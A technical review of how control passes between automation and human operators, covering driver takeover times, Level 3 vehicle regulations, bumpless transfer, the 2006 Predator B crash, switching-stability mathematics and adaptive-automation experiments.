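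Different aids help with different steps of taking back control. Lu and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Naujoks and colleagues in which drivers reacted faster to a warning with sound than to a purely visual one. Telpaz and colleagues found in 2015 that vibration also sped up responses. These signals mainly help drivers notice the request to take over. In a 2014 experiment, Lorenz and colleagues projected a safe corridor onto the driver's view of the road, and people drove better after the request than without the projection. The corridor helps drivers decide where to steer.

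### Drivers use the time they have

In a well-known takeover experiment, Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Schwarz, Brown and colleagues report in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control* that drivers could take over within a couple of seconds in both conditions. But drivers given five seconds braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots. Those given seven seconds used some of the extra time to decide what to do, which helped them avoid sudden braking.

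A driver who brakes hard after two seconds without checking the mirror has a short takeover time but might cause a collision with the car behind. More generally, Lu and colleagues found in their review that drivers took over worse when they had less warning, judged by crashes and by how violently the car braked or swerved. Drivers also needed more time when traffic was dense.

Drivers with little time respond quickly because they have to. Schwarz and colleagues describe a test-track study, funded by the US road safety agency NHTSA, that compared an urgent alert with a staged one. The staged alert began with a tone and a message to prepare for manual control, then asked the driver with increasing urgency to switch off the automation. Drivers responded to the urgent alert in 2.1 seconds on average when there was a hazard outside the car, and in 2.3 seconds when there was none. They took 17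 seconds to respond to the staged alert, perhaps partly because its first message included a countdown, which gave them a reason to wait.

The 17-second and 2.1-second times both depend on what the warning told drivers to do, so they don't show that drivers needed 17 seconds or were ready after 2.1 seconds.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when prompted, with no time pressure and no danger ahead. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds after monitoring the automation and 6.1 seconds after reading. The slowest responses took about 26 seconds after monitoring and 21 seconds after reading. Planned takeovers, such as those before a motorway exit, are closer to these conditions than to an emergency, so a designer can reasonably have the car prompt the driver much earlier than it could for a sudden obstacle.

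The largest synthesis of takeover times is probably *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), in which Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies. The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds. People took over faster when the situation was more urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the takeover request included sound or vibration. They were slower if they had been holding a device or doing a visual task.

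The 2.7-second average is unsuitable as a design figure. Urgency makes people respond faster, so the average will be low if many of the scenarios tested are urgent. The effect of earlier takeovers also suggests that a practised participant will outperform a car owner who has not had a takeover request for months.

### Averages hide slow drivers

A car has to be safe for slow drivers as well as typical ones, and an average says little about them. To see how little, suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for response times, with many fairly quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. If the median is $m$ seconds, the share of takeovers that last longer than 10 seconds is

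$$P(T > 10) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln 10 - \ln m}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\sigma$ measures how spread out the times are. The table compares two made-up groups of drivers with the same average.

| | Narrow spread ($\sigma = 0.3$) | Wide spread ($\sigma = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time | 3.6 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| Median takeover time | 3.4 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
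| Takeovers longer than 10 seconds | About 1 in 5,500 | About 1 in 45 |

The second group has a lower median takeover time, so a designer who looked only at medians might prefer it, even though it has more than 100 times as many slow takeovers.

Small experiments often miss these slow drivers. If 20 people from the second group each did one takeover, there would be a 64% chance that none of them took longer than 10 seconds. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 takeover in 1,000 takes longer than 10 seconds, researchers would need to observe about 3,000 takeovers, all within that time. Volunteers in a simulator are also less likely than car owners to be drunk, ill or fast asleep, so very slow takeovers are probably more common on real roads than in experiments.

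### When does the driver settle down?

Schwarz and colleagues measured what happens after the driver takes over. Twenty people each made two half-hour drives in a high-fidelity simulator that reproduced a car's movements. While the automation drove, participants answered trivia questions on a tablet and were promised a $15 bonus for a high score.

In one drive, a more capable system handled roadworks, missing lane markings and a sharp curve by itself. In the other, a less capable system asked the driver to take over 10 seconds before each of these events. Both systems also gave up control 30 seconds before a planned exit and when the car approached a slow vehicle. For the slow vehicle, the more capable system gave 10 seconds' warning and the other gave 5. The researchers recorded when drivers physically took over, where they looked, and how steadily they steered.

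After drivers physically took back control, their driving took 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 540 to 900 metres in that time.

Merat, Jamson and colleagues found something similar in 2014. In their experiment, drivers had to resume control either every six minutes or when they had looked away from the road for more than 10 seconds. According to Schwarz and colleagues, the results suggest that drivers take around 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise it completely. Lu and colleagues conclude from this experiment and two others that drivers generally do better after a takeover if they could anticipate it or had been watching the road more.

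These figures for the time to settle are less precise than they look. Schwarz and colleagues calculated some steering measures over a moving 15-second window. A single jerk of the wheel can affect such a measure for up to 15 seconds, so the calculation may account for some of the apparent delay. The time to settle also depends on what counts as normal. A few extra steering corrections are probably harmless on a straight, empty road but may not be beside a lorry.

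Even so, a rule that only requires drivers to touch the controls before the automation switches off could leave them in charge before they can control the car steadily, in a situation the automation could not handle.

### From takeover times to rules

In UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping at Level 3, a takeover request is called a *transition demand*. The car has to keep driving while the demand is active. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, such as slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. It normally does this no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. The system also has to check throughout the drive that the driver is available, based on signs such as eye movements or use of the controls.

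Ten seconds is longer than most takeovers in experiments but shorter than the slowest, so the minimum risk manoeuvre is essential. The car also needs enough room to wait for a response and then stop. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres during a 10-second wait and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, for a total of 524 metres.

This limits what a takeover request can be used for. A car that first detects a stopped lorry 200 metres ahead will reach it in 5.5 seconds, so it can't give the driver 10 seconds to take over. It has to brake or swerve by itself. Requests are better suited to events the car can predict well in advance, such as the end of the motorway or approaching bad weather.

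Cars also travel farther during the warning period at higher speeds. Early systems in Germany worked only up to 60 km/h, at which a car covers 167 metres during a 10-second warning. S&P Global (2026) reports that regulators recently extended Regulation 157 to automated lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car covers about 361 metres in 10 seconds.

British law does not set a fixed time for drivers to take back control. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a transition demand as a demand that the person in charge take control by the end of a "transition period", which begins when the vehicle communicates the demand. In a report that recommended such an Act, the Scottish Law Commission's requirements for these demands included a clear signal to several senses and enough time to gain situation awareness. The time requirement is closer to what drivers need according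 to the experiments, but it is harder to test than a fixed number of seconds.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They also cover Level 3 systems. The rules come in two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, such as EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China, and takes effect in each country only once that country writes it into its own rules.

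Regulation 185 is not yet in force either. A notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) still describes it as a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

The new texts rely less on fixed tests than on a *safety case*, a documented, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Mondaq, the requirements also include managing transitions between automated and manual driving, performing safe fallback manoeuvres, and dealing with foreseeable misuse. Manufacturers must report collisions and emergency manoeuvres after the vehicles go on sale.

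*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of the global regulation by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says that a system that depends on a fallback user must verify that the user is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state.

A readiness check could address the weakness of a fixed warning period, because the car wouldn't hand control to a sleepy driver until they were awake. But the check has to measure whether the driver has noticed nearby traffic, such as a motorcycle in the next lane. Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road show only that the driver has completed the first few steps of a takeover.

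A safety case could deal with this by including data on how people drive in the 30 seconds after a transfer. Otherwise, a manufacturer might make its automation look safe by handing over control whenever driving gets difficult, since any crash that followed would happen while a person was driving.

How the car should release control is still under discussion. In a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a group including Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway suggests that the automation reduce its control gradually, and take full control again if the person isn't controlling the vehicle safely. This resembles an *interlocked transition*, in which the party giving up control withdraws only after clear signs that the other has taken it. The car would also stop other activities, such as films on its screen, at the start of the procedure. If there wasn't enough time for a transition, the car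 would have to go straight to its fallback.

In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative says that the national rule builds on the draft global regulation and adds more specific provisions. That rule, GB 44721-2026, is China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). It requires Level 3 systems to monitor the driver's ability to take over.

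### Why carmakers withdrew Level 3 systems

While regulators were completing these rules, the best-known Level 3 systems were disappearing from new cars. electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) reported in January that Mercedes-Benz was pausing its system, Drive Pilot. S&P Global says BMW is dropping its Personal Pilot from the revised 7 Series, and that Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025.

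The systems were expensive and drivers could rarely use them. In Germany, they cost €6,000 to €7,000 and at first worked only on approved motorways, in good weather and at low speed. Mercedes later raised its system's speed limit to 95 km/h. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked on certain highways in California and Nevada at up to 40 mph, and only in clear daylight. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that owners had to buy the hardware and pay $2,500 a year. EVMagz reports that the American version also needed a vehicle ahead to follow, and gave drivers 10 seconds to take back control after a request.

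Law and liability made it harder to widen these limits. S&P Global says that the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is active, and that only a few countries, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, had put the extended Regulation 157 into national law. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes cited the system's limited value to customers and the difficulty of certifying it state by state in the US. BMW's head of research and development said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable.

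None of these reasons involves drivers taking over badly, so the withdrawals are weak evidence about whether Level 3 takeovers are safe. Liability may have led manufacturers to favour conditions in which takeovers were easier, such as slow traffic in good weather, and with so few cars, it is hard to learn much from their record. The evidence on takeovers at 130 km/h still comes mainly from simulators.

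Carmakers are replacing these Level 3 systems with advanced Level 2 features, which S&P Global expects to spread much faster than Level 3 up to 2030. BMW's version allows hands-off driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h, but the driver stays legally responsible and the car monitors them. Drivers still have to take back control when needed, but without a guaranteed warning period. A Level 3 driver could expect 10 seconds to put down a book, whereas a Level 2 driver has to be ready immediately. Drivers in several fatal Level 2 crashes were not.

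## What makes a transition of control stable

A driver who gets plenty of warning can still have a bad takeover. The car might stop steering before the driver starts, the wheel might jerk as control changes hands, or the car might take control back just as the driver has settled in. A transition is stable if it avoids all of these problems:

- someone is in control throughout, and the two parties don't work against each other
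- the process doesn't jump at the moment of transfer
- control then stays put long enough for any disturbance to die down

Control engineers know how to prevent jumps and rapid switching when control passes between machines. Their methods only partly apply to people, because an engineer can set a controller's starting values but not a driver's.

### No gap and no clash

In a *control deficit*, the two parties together exercise too little control because each acts as if the other has it. For example, a driver may believe the car is steering after its software has left the steering to the driver. In a *control surplus*, they exercise too much because both act as if they have control. The driver might turn towards an exit while the lane-keeping motor pulls the wheel back.

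A deficit can arise even when both the person and the automation are contributing. Suppose the car supplies 20% of the steering effort that a bend requires and leaves the rest to the driver. If the driver thinks the car is supplying most of it and adds only another 20%, the car will run wide.

HAVEit, a European Union project that built prototypes of highly automated cars and trucks around 2010, treated a deficit of control as more dangerous than a surplus. A surplus mainly annoyed drivers, and the car could resolve it by giving them more control, whereas a deficit could end in a crash. This ranking makes sense if the driver can overpower the steering motor, but it may not hold for machines that would overpower the person.

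The project's safeguard was the interlocked transition, which it used for transfers in both directions. When the car handed over to the driver, this worked as follows:

1. The car asked the driver to take over before it reached a limit that it could foresee.
2. It kept driving while it waited for signs that the driver had taken control. These were hands on the wheel, force on the wheel or a pedal, or a press of the button for a lower level of automation.
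3. Once it detected these signs, it withdrew.
4. If the driver didn't respond to escalating alarms, the car carried out a minimum risk manoeuvre and stayed where it had stopped until the driver took over.

Pilots have a spoken version of this. One says "I take control" and the other answers "You have it".

An interlock makes the two periods of control overlap, which creates a brief surplus of control but avoids a deficit. The car must therefore be able to keep driving safely until the driver is ready. If its only forward camera fails without warning, it can't do this, so it needs a fallback that works without the camera.

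The interlock is also only as reliable as the signs it uses to detect that a driver is ready. A driver who wakes up and grabs the wheel in alarm would satisfy it without being ready to take over.

Transfers from a person to automation can also fail, because the person may give up control before the automation has accepted it. A driver who presses the button for automatic steering may let go of the wheel at once, even if the car has rejected the command because it can't detect the lane markings. The car can signal clearly whether it has accepted control, but the driver may not wait for the signal.

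Drivers in the project's tests understood every design for transitions they started themselves, although some designs matched their expectations better than others. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how many deficits the interlocks would prevent in years of ordinary driving.

### No jolt

Even if control passes cleanly, the new controller may start with the wrong output. Engineers call a transfer that avoids this *bumpless*.

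Take the operator who heats a tank to 80 degrees with a steam valve. A common type of automatic controller sets the valve opening $u$, in percent, by the formula

$$u = Ke + I$$

Here $e$ is the error, the target temperature minus the actual temperature; $K$ is the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to the error; and $I$ is a stored term. Without $I$, the valve would close completely whenever the tank reached 80 degrees, and the tank would cool down again. The controller adjusts $I$ gradually, adding to it while the tank is too cold and subtracting from it while the tank is too hot.

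Suppose the operator has been working by hand and has the valve 60% open. The tank is at 75 degrees, so the error is 5, and the gain is 2. For the valve to stay where it is when the operator switches to automatic, the stored term has to satisfy

$$60 = 2 \times 5 + I, \quad \text{so} \quad I = 50$$

If the stored term is instead still 20 from yesterday, when the plant needed less steam, the controller's output will be $2 \times 5 + 20 = 30$. The valve opening drops by half while the tank is already too cold. The controller will eventually correct this, but if the stored term grows by 1 point a minute at this error, regaining the 30 points could take up to half an hour.

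To avoid a jolt when the operator switches to automatic control, the controller must keep recalculating the stored term during manual operation as the operator's valve setting minus $Ke$, so that the term has the right value whenever the switch happens. When the operator switches back to manual, the manual control has to start from the controller's last output. A bumpless transfer preserves the current output even if it is wrong, so it prevents a jolt but doesn't correct a badly set valve.

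A driver's feel for how far to turn the wheel is something like a stored term. Russell and colleagues found in 2016 that drivers had to readjust their steering after taking over from automation. One likely reason is that the same turn of the wheel moves a car sideways much faster at 110 km/h than at 50 km/h. A driver who last steered in a town and takes over on a motorway may therefore overcorrect at first, even if the wheel is in the right position at the transfer. The car can't give the driver the right feel, so the driver has to regain it by steering.

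### The Predator B crash near Nogales

In 2006, an uncrewed aircraft crashed because the controls that took over were in the wrong position. US Customs and Border Protection was using the aircraft, a Predator B, to watch the Mexican border at night. It came down near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the agency, describes two nearly identical consoles in the ground control station. The pilot flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could transfer control of the aircraft to the camera console, but this changed what that console's levers did.

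| Position of the condition lever | When the console controls the camera | When the console controls the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the camera's iris | Opens the engine's fuel valve |
| Middle | Locks the iris | Closes the fuel valve, which stops the engine |
| Back | Narrows the iris | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, so the checklist told pilots to match the levers on the two consoles before transferring control.

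That night, the pilot's console froze, so he asked the agent at the camera console to move and transferred control there. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), he said he was in a hurry, and he did not use the checklist or match the levers on the two consoles, so the transfer cut off the fuel.

An engine warning appeared four seconds later, but on a crowded screen where it had no priority over other warnings. The audible alarm used the same tone for every fault. A technician heard it and thought the satellite link had failed. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why, and concluded that the second console had frozen too.

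He decided to cut the data link, which would make the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet and follow a programmed route. With its engine stopped, it could only glide down. It had also switched off its satellite link to save battery power, and its automatic ignition system couldn't work without that link. The aircraft hit the ground about 17 minutes after the transfer.

The NTSB's probable causes included the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of the flight instructor who was supposed to be with him. But his employer had not prepared him well for the transfer. He had 519 hours on an earlier model, whose console had no such lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. His training records showed no instruction in switching between consoles, and he had not completed the handover exercises in the syllabus.

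The design also made the error likely. A log listed 16 console freezes in the four and a half months before the crash, so hurried transfers were foreseeable. In 2004, the engine of a very similar Coast Guard aircraft stopped when its crew switched positions, but they restarted it. The NTSB wrote that giving one lever two functions could cause an unsafe condition if people didn't follow the procedures.

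The crash happened even though it was clear who was in control. The pilot had announced the transfer, the agent had left the room, and the second console was working. A bumpless transfer probably would have prevented the crash.

A proposal made after the accident would block transfers while the two consoles' levers did not match. The NTSB had not been able to assess it by the time of the letter, because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the design details. A block would have stopped this transfer, but when the first console is frozen, it would also leave nobody able to steer the aircraft until the pilot had matched every lever. The second console could instead take over with the aircraft's existing settings and ignore each lever until the pilot had moved it to the matching position.

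### No rapid switching back and forth

Suppose a car gives the driver control when its confidence in its lane position falls below 50%, and takes control back when confidence rises above 50%. On a road with worn markings, confidence might vary between 48% and 52%, so control could switch several times a minute.

*Hysteresis* prevents repeated switching by using two thresholds. The car might hand over below 40% and resume only above 70%, so that small fluctuations don't switch control back and forth. A *minimum dwell time* keeps control in the same place for a fixed period after each switch, whatever the signal does. This helps when the signal swings quickly across both thresholds, as it might when a row of trees casts shadows on the road. But a dwell time can also leave control with a person or system that can no longer exercise it, so it needs an exception for emergencies.

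Two controllers that each keep a process stable can make it unstable if control alternates between them too quickly. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) explains the standard solution, which is to set a minimum time between switches, called the dwell time. Each switch may add energy to the process, and the dwell time should be long enough for the controllers to dissipate it.

Let $V$ be a measure of how far the process is from where it should be. For a car, it might combine the distance from the lane centre with the error in direction. Suppose $V$ shrinks at a rate of $\lambda$ per second between switches, and each switch can multiply it by up to $\mu$. After $t$ seconds and $N$ switches,

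$$V(t) \le \mu^{N} e^{-\lambda t} V(0)$$

If the switches are $\tau$ seconds apart, each cycle multiplies $V$ by at most $\mu e^{-\lambda \tau}$. This is less than 1 when

$$\tau > \frac{\ln \mu}{\lambda}$$

With a multiplier of 4 and a decay rate of 0.2 per second, the switches must be more than $\ln 4 / 0.2 \approx 6.9$ seconds apart. The table shows the worst case for three intervals.

| Time between switches | Change in $V$ over one cycle | $V$ after a minute, compared with the start |
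|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Grows by 47% | About 100 times as large |
| 6.9 seconds | No change | The same |
| 10 seconds | Falls by 46% | About one fortieth |

Smoother transfers allow faster switching. If bumpless transfer reduced the multiplier from 4 to 1.5, the minimum interval would fall to about 2 seconds.

A fixed minimum is stricter than it needs to be, because a few quick switches do no lasting harm if a long quiet period follows. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that switching between stable linear systems is safe as long as it is slow on average. Their condition limits the number of switches in any period of length $t$:

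$$N \le N_0 + \frac{t}{\tau_a}$$

The average dwell time $\tau_a$ has to be long enough, again more than 6.9 seconds in the example. $N_0$ allows for a burst of switches. According to a summary on SciSpace, the paper also extends the result to some nonlinear systems and shows that a form of hysteresis can produce switching that is slow enough on average.

The average condition guarantees that the error eventually dies out, but the error can grow large first. Three switches in quick succession could multiply $V$ by $4^3 = 64$, and $V$ would then take about 21 seconds without another switch to return to its original value. A car could leave the road in that time, so a minimum dwell time is safer for driving than an average one.

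The two rules also don't always require the same interval. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give a counterexample showing that an interval long enough as a minimum may not be long enough as an average. The 6.9-second figure works for both rules because it is based on the worst case at every switch.

These calculations assume that whoever has control starts reducing the error immediately, but a driver who has just looked up from a book may not. In the simulator study by Schwarz and colleagues, drivers took 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal driving. If a driver didn't reduce the error for the first 15 seconds and then reduced it at the usual rate, offsetting the effect of one switch would take about 22 seconds of manual driving instead of 6.9. It would take longer if the driver's first corrections made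 the error worse.

Even 22 seconds may be too short, because steady steering doesn't prove that the driver understands the traffic. The formula also doesn't account for earlier switches. After nine switches in five minutes, a person may have lost track of who is supposed to be steering, which could cause a control deficit.

### Models that put a price on switching

A designer could also assign a penalty to each switch and calculate when a change of control is worth it. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) presents a model of this kind. Their two 2026 papers, *Flip-Team* and *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, extend it.

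In the basic version, the person and the automation have the same goal, and one of them has control at any moment. A switch carries a penalty of $h$ for the person's part, which covers mental effort and the risk of the transition, and $a$ for the automation's part. If the automation doesn't accept a switch, the person can try to override it, which works with probability $p$.

Let $D$ be the amount that human control would save over the rest of the task, excluding switching costs. When the automation is in control, there are three sensible options.

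| Option | Expected net saving |
|---|---|
| The automation keeps control | 0 |
| The person tries to override it | $pD - h$ |
| Both agree that the person takes over | $D - h - a$ |

The best option is the one with the largest saving. An override can be best only if $p$ is at least $h/(h+a)$. Banik and Hovakimyan use $h = 0.3$ and $a = 0.2$ in one simulation, which gives a threshold of 0.6.

When the person is in control, both must agree before the automation takes over, so it should take over only if this would save more than $h + a = 0.5$. If $p$ is below 0.6, the person should also take over only if this would save more than 0.5. Control therefore stays where it is unless a change offers a clear benefit. The switching costs produce this hysteresis without anyone having to choose two thresholds.

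However, the published rule appears to contain a mistake. It calls for an agreed takeover whenever $D$ is greater than $a/(1-p)$ and an override isn't the best choice. If $p$ is 0.3, that threshold is about 0.29, so when $D$ is 0.4, parties following the rule would use 0.5 to make a switch that saves only 0.4. The proof in *Flip-Team* compares an agreed takeover with an override, but not with leaving the automation in control.

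Switching costs also don't guarantee a minimum interval between switches. In one *Flip-Team* example, the calculated policy alternates when $p$ is 0.55, although the mistake in the rule may contribute to this.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated drone descending to a target height.

| Strategy | Total cost | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| The model's policy | 40.5 | 1.8 |
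| Human control throughout | 43.2 | 0 |
| Automation throughout | 45.6 | 0 |
| Human control whenever the error exceeds a fixed limit | 55.3 | 0.92 |

The cost under the model's policy was 6% lower than under human control and 11% lower than under automation. The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which contradicts the results. Poor timing seems to explain the fixed limit's bad performance better than the unnecessary switches Banik and Hovakimyan suggest, since the fixed limit caused only about half as many switches as their own policy.

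The descent lasts three seconds, and control changes hands almost twice in that time, which no real operator could manage. The simulation allows it because the "human" is a formula that reacts more strongly to errors than the automation's formula and works at full strength from the first instant. The simulated person never has to look up, work out what is happening or get used to the controls again. The switching cost is meant to cover such difficulties, but it doesn't depend on how long the person has been out of control, and it doesn't make their control worse afterwards.

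The two papers also use $p$ to mean different things. In *Flip-Team*, it is the probability that an attempted override succeeds, given delays and other features of the interface. In the drone paper, it is the probability that the person chooses to override, which may depend on trust and workload. The formulas are the same, but a low $p$ would call for a better override button under the first meaning and a more alert supervisor under the second.

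Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating $p$ from how often people override the automation when it has not asked for help. This could be misleading, because an attentive supervisor of good automation will rarely have a reason to intervene, so the estimate would not distinguish them from someone who has stopped watching.

All three papers leave experiments with real people to future work. Before such a model could be used to time real takeovers, it would need to represent a human controller who starts out slow and clumsy and improves over some tens of seconds. With that change, the best policy would probably switch control less often and start each transfer to the person well before the automation reached its limits.

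## Who should start a transition, and whether to share control instead

A transition without gaps or jolts can still go badly if it surprises the person. People who start a transition themselves expect it, but an overloaded operator may be too busy to ask for help or may not notice that they need it. The machine could start the transition instead, or propose it and wait for the person to agree. Designers can also avoid most transitions by having the person and the machine continuously share control of the same steering wheel or stick.

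### Adaptive and adaptable automation

In *adaptive automation*, the machine decides when a task passes between it and the person, while in *adaptable automation* the person decides. An adaptive controller for the heated tank might take over the valve when the operator falls behind with other alarms, and return it when the workload drops. With an adaptable controller, control of the valve passes only when the operator presses a button.

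*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001), a report for NASA, describes two kinds of trigger for adaptive systems. Some systems react to the operator's current performance or to physiological signals such as brain activity. These systems respond to the actual operator, but they can cycle between modes so rapidly that people lose track of which one is active. Other systems switch at points that designers chose in advance, such as a particular phase of a mission. These switches are easier to predict, but they may not help in an emergency that nobody planned for.

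Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a form of adaptable automation they called delegation. The person instructs the automation as a manager would instruct a capable employee, in as much or as little detail as they like. The tank operator might say only "hold 80 degrees", or might add that the temperature must rise slowly and that the controller must ask before opening the valve past 70%. Miller and Parasuraman compared this to a sports team using a playbook, where the captain calls a named play and the players work out the details.

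Delegation takes effort because the person has to decide what to hand over and when. According to Miller and Parasuraman, adaptive automation saves the person that work but is harder to predict.

### Switching every ten minutes

In an early test of frequent switching, Parasuraman and colleagues used the same flight simulation as in their work on complacency. Twenty-four adults in four groups did tracking, gauge and fuel tasks. Three of the groups did all the tasks by hand for ten minutes, had a computer do one of them for ten minutes, then did them all by hand again, going through this sequence four times. The computer did a different task for each of these groups. The fourth group never had automation.

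People tracked the target better and responded faster to the gauges while the computer did one of the other tasks. These gains shrank with practice. The researchers found no lasting drop in performance when the task returned to them.

With only six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop. The switches also followed a fixed schedule, so the automation wasn't adapting to anyone. And because no group had one task automated throughout, people may have done better simply because they had less to do. Montgomery describes a more informative experiment on this point from 1996, in which Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy briefly returned the gauges to people when a performance criterion triggered the switch. Those people then detected more errors than people whose gauges stayed automated.

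### Signalling a switch instead of making it

Montgomery's own two experiments varied who started the switch. Students kept the water in two reservoirs between set levels, clicked on a bar when it turned red, and reset any of four gauges that rose too high. A computer could take over the gauges, and pressing a gauge key while it controlled them counted as a mode error.

In the first experiment, 17 students tried several arrangements. When the computer started a switch, it did so because the student's performance had crossed a threshold, and it announced the switch with a tone and a change on the screen. The last column of the table is a rough estimate made by multiplying the other two columns.

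| Who started the switches | Screen updates with gauges automated | Mode errors per update | Approximate errors per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, in both directions | 19 | 1.4% | 0.3 |
| Computer to automation, student back to manual | 53 | 6.1% | 3.2 |
| Computer, in both directions | 30 | 9.4% | 2.8 |

The second experiment, with 18 students, replaced the last arrangement. The computer now sounded a tone when a switch was due in either direction, and the student pressed a key to make the switch. If the student ignored the tone, the mode label changed colour in steps until it was red. The rate of mode errors no longer differed significantly from the rate when the computer started only the switches to automation. Montgomery concluded that involving the operator had reduced the errors.

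That conclusion is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. No student used both the signalled and the fully automatic switches, and the two experiments had different participants and difficulty levels. The second experiment did not find a difference, but there may still have been one.

The original difference may also be partly an artefact of the measure. If people mostly press the wrong key just after a switch, when they are already reaching for it, short spells of automation will produce more errors per update even if each switch is equally confusing. By the rough count in the table, the computer's two-way switching caused no more errors than its one-way switching.

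The advantage of letting the student start every switch is more convincing, because it appears in both columns. It also appeared in the second experiment, though the difference was significant only when the reservoir task was hard. But in the first experiment, students who started every switch handled 86% of the high gauge readings, compared with 95% under the best arrangement in which the computer started the switches to automation. These students may have kept control of the gauges because they earned points only for the ones they reset by hand.

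### Voluntary and forced handoffs among Army pilots

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested consent directly in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a report from a US Army laboratory. Twenty-four Army aviators did four simultaneous tasks that resembled cockpit work: tracking, watching lights, managing fuel and answering radio calls. A model estimated their workload from the demands of the tasks. When the estimate got too high or too low, the system either suggested that the pilot hand over or take back a particular task, or made the change itself. Each pilot spent ten minutes with each kind of handoff on each of two displays, one of which had an extra panel showing the workload estimate and the thresholds for switching.

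The table averages the results over the two displays. Comprehension and perception are scores out of 1 from questions the pilots answered while the simulation was frozen.

| Measure | Forced | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Perception | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Radio task score | 44 | 69 |
| Time spent watching the fuel task while automated | 26% | 13% |

The better comprehension under voluntary handoffs is unsurprising, since one question was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and a pilot who flipped the switch can answer that more easily. That knowledge is still useful because it can prevent mode errors. Deciding about handoffs may also take attention away from the instruments, which could explain the lower perception score.

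Vogl and colleagues treat the shorter time spent watching the automated task as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It could just as well reflect complacency, since the automation was only about 80% reliable. The pilots' own trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of handoff.

The comparison also combines two differences, because pilots under forced handoffs did not choose when a switch happened and could not reverse it. A system that switches by itself but lets the pilot switch back might do nearly as well as one that asks first.

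The report recommends hiding the extra panel by default, on the grounds that it raised workload and impaired awareness, but the published averages mostly contradict this. With the reverse scoring undone, multitasking efficiency was 0.80 with the panel and 0.63 without it, and scores for predicting what would happen next were 0.63 with it and 0.29 without. Comprehension was somewhat better without the panel, and workload ratings were about the same. Either the table or the recommendation is wrong, so the experiment is poor evidence against informative displays.

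### Drivers who take over by choice

In both experiments, the automation took over side tasks from busy people. By contrast, a driver who has been reading has to take over the main task.

In *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving* (Maggi, Romano and Carsten, 2020), 16 drivers took over the steering in a motorway simulator while the car continued to control its speed. Before each takeover, the drivers spent five minutes searching for arrows on a laptop. In some trials, a recorded voice then asked them to take over. In others, they were to start the takeover themselves after 280 searches. In both cases, they put their hands on the wheel and pressed a button, with no time limit.

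Drivers took 5.0 seconds on average to request control when the car prompted them to take over, and 9.5 seconds when they started the takeover themselves. The slowest 5% took more than 8 seconds in the first case and more than 33 in the second. Drivers who started the takeover also held the wheel for about a second longer before pressing the button. Maggi and colleagues suggest that these drivers were checking whether they were ready, in which case the delay was good.

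The car then released the steering in one of four ways. It could release it immediately, keep steering strongly for a while first, or use one of two more gradual designs that later resisted a lane change if there was a vehicle in the blind spot. The first stage of the release lasted 2, 7 or 15 seconds. While the car was steering strongly, drivers who had started the takeover themselves applied 46% more torque than drivers the car had asked to take over. When the car gave little or no help, the two groups applied about the same torque. People who decide to take control apparently expect to get it, so a slow release may annoy them even if it suits drivers who were asked to take over.

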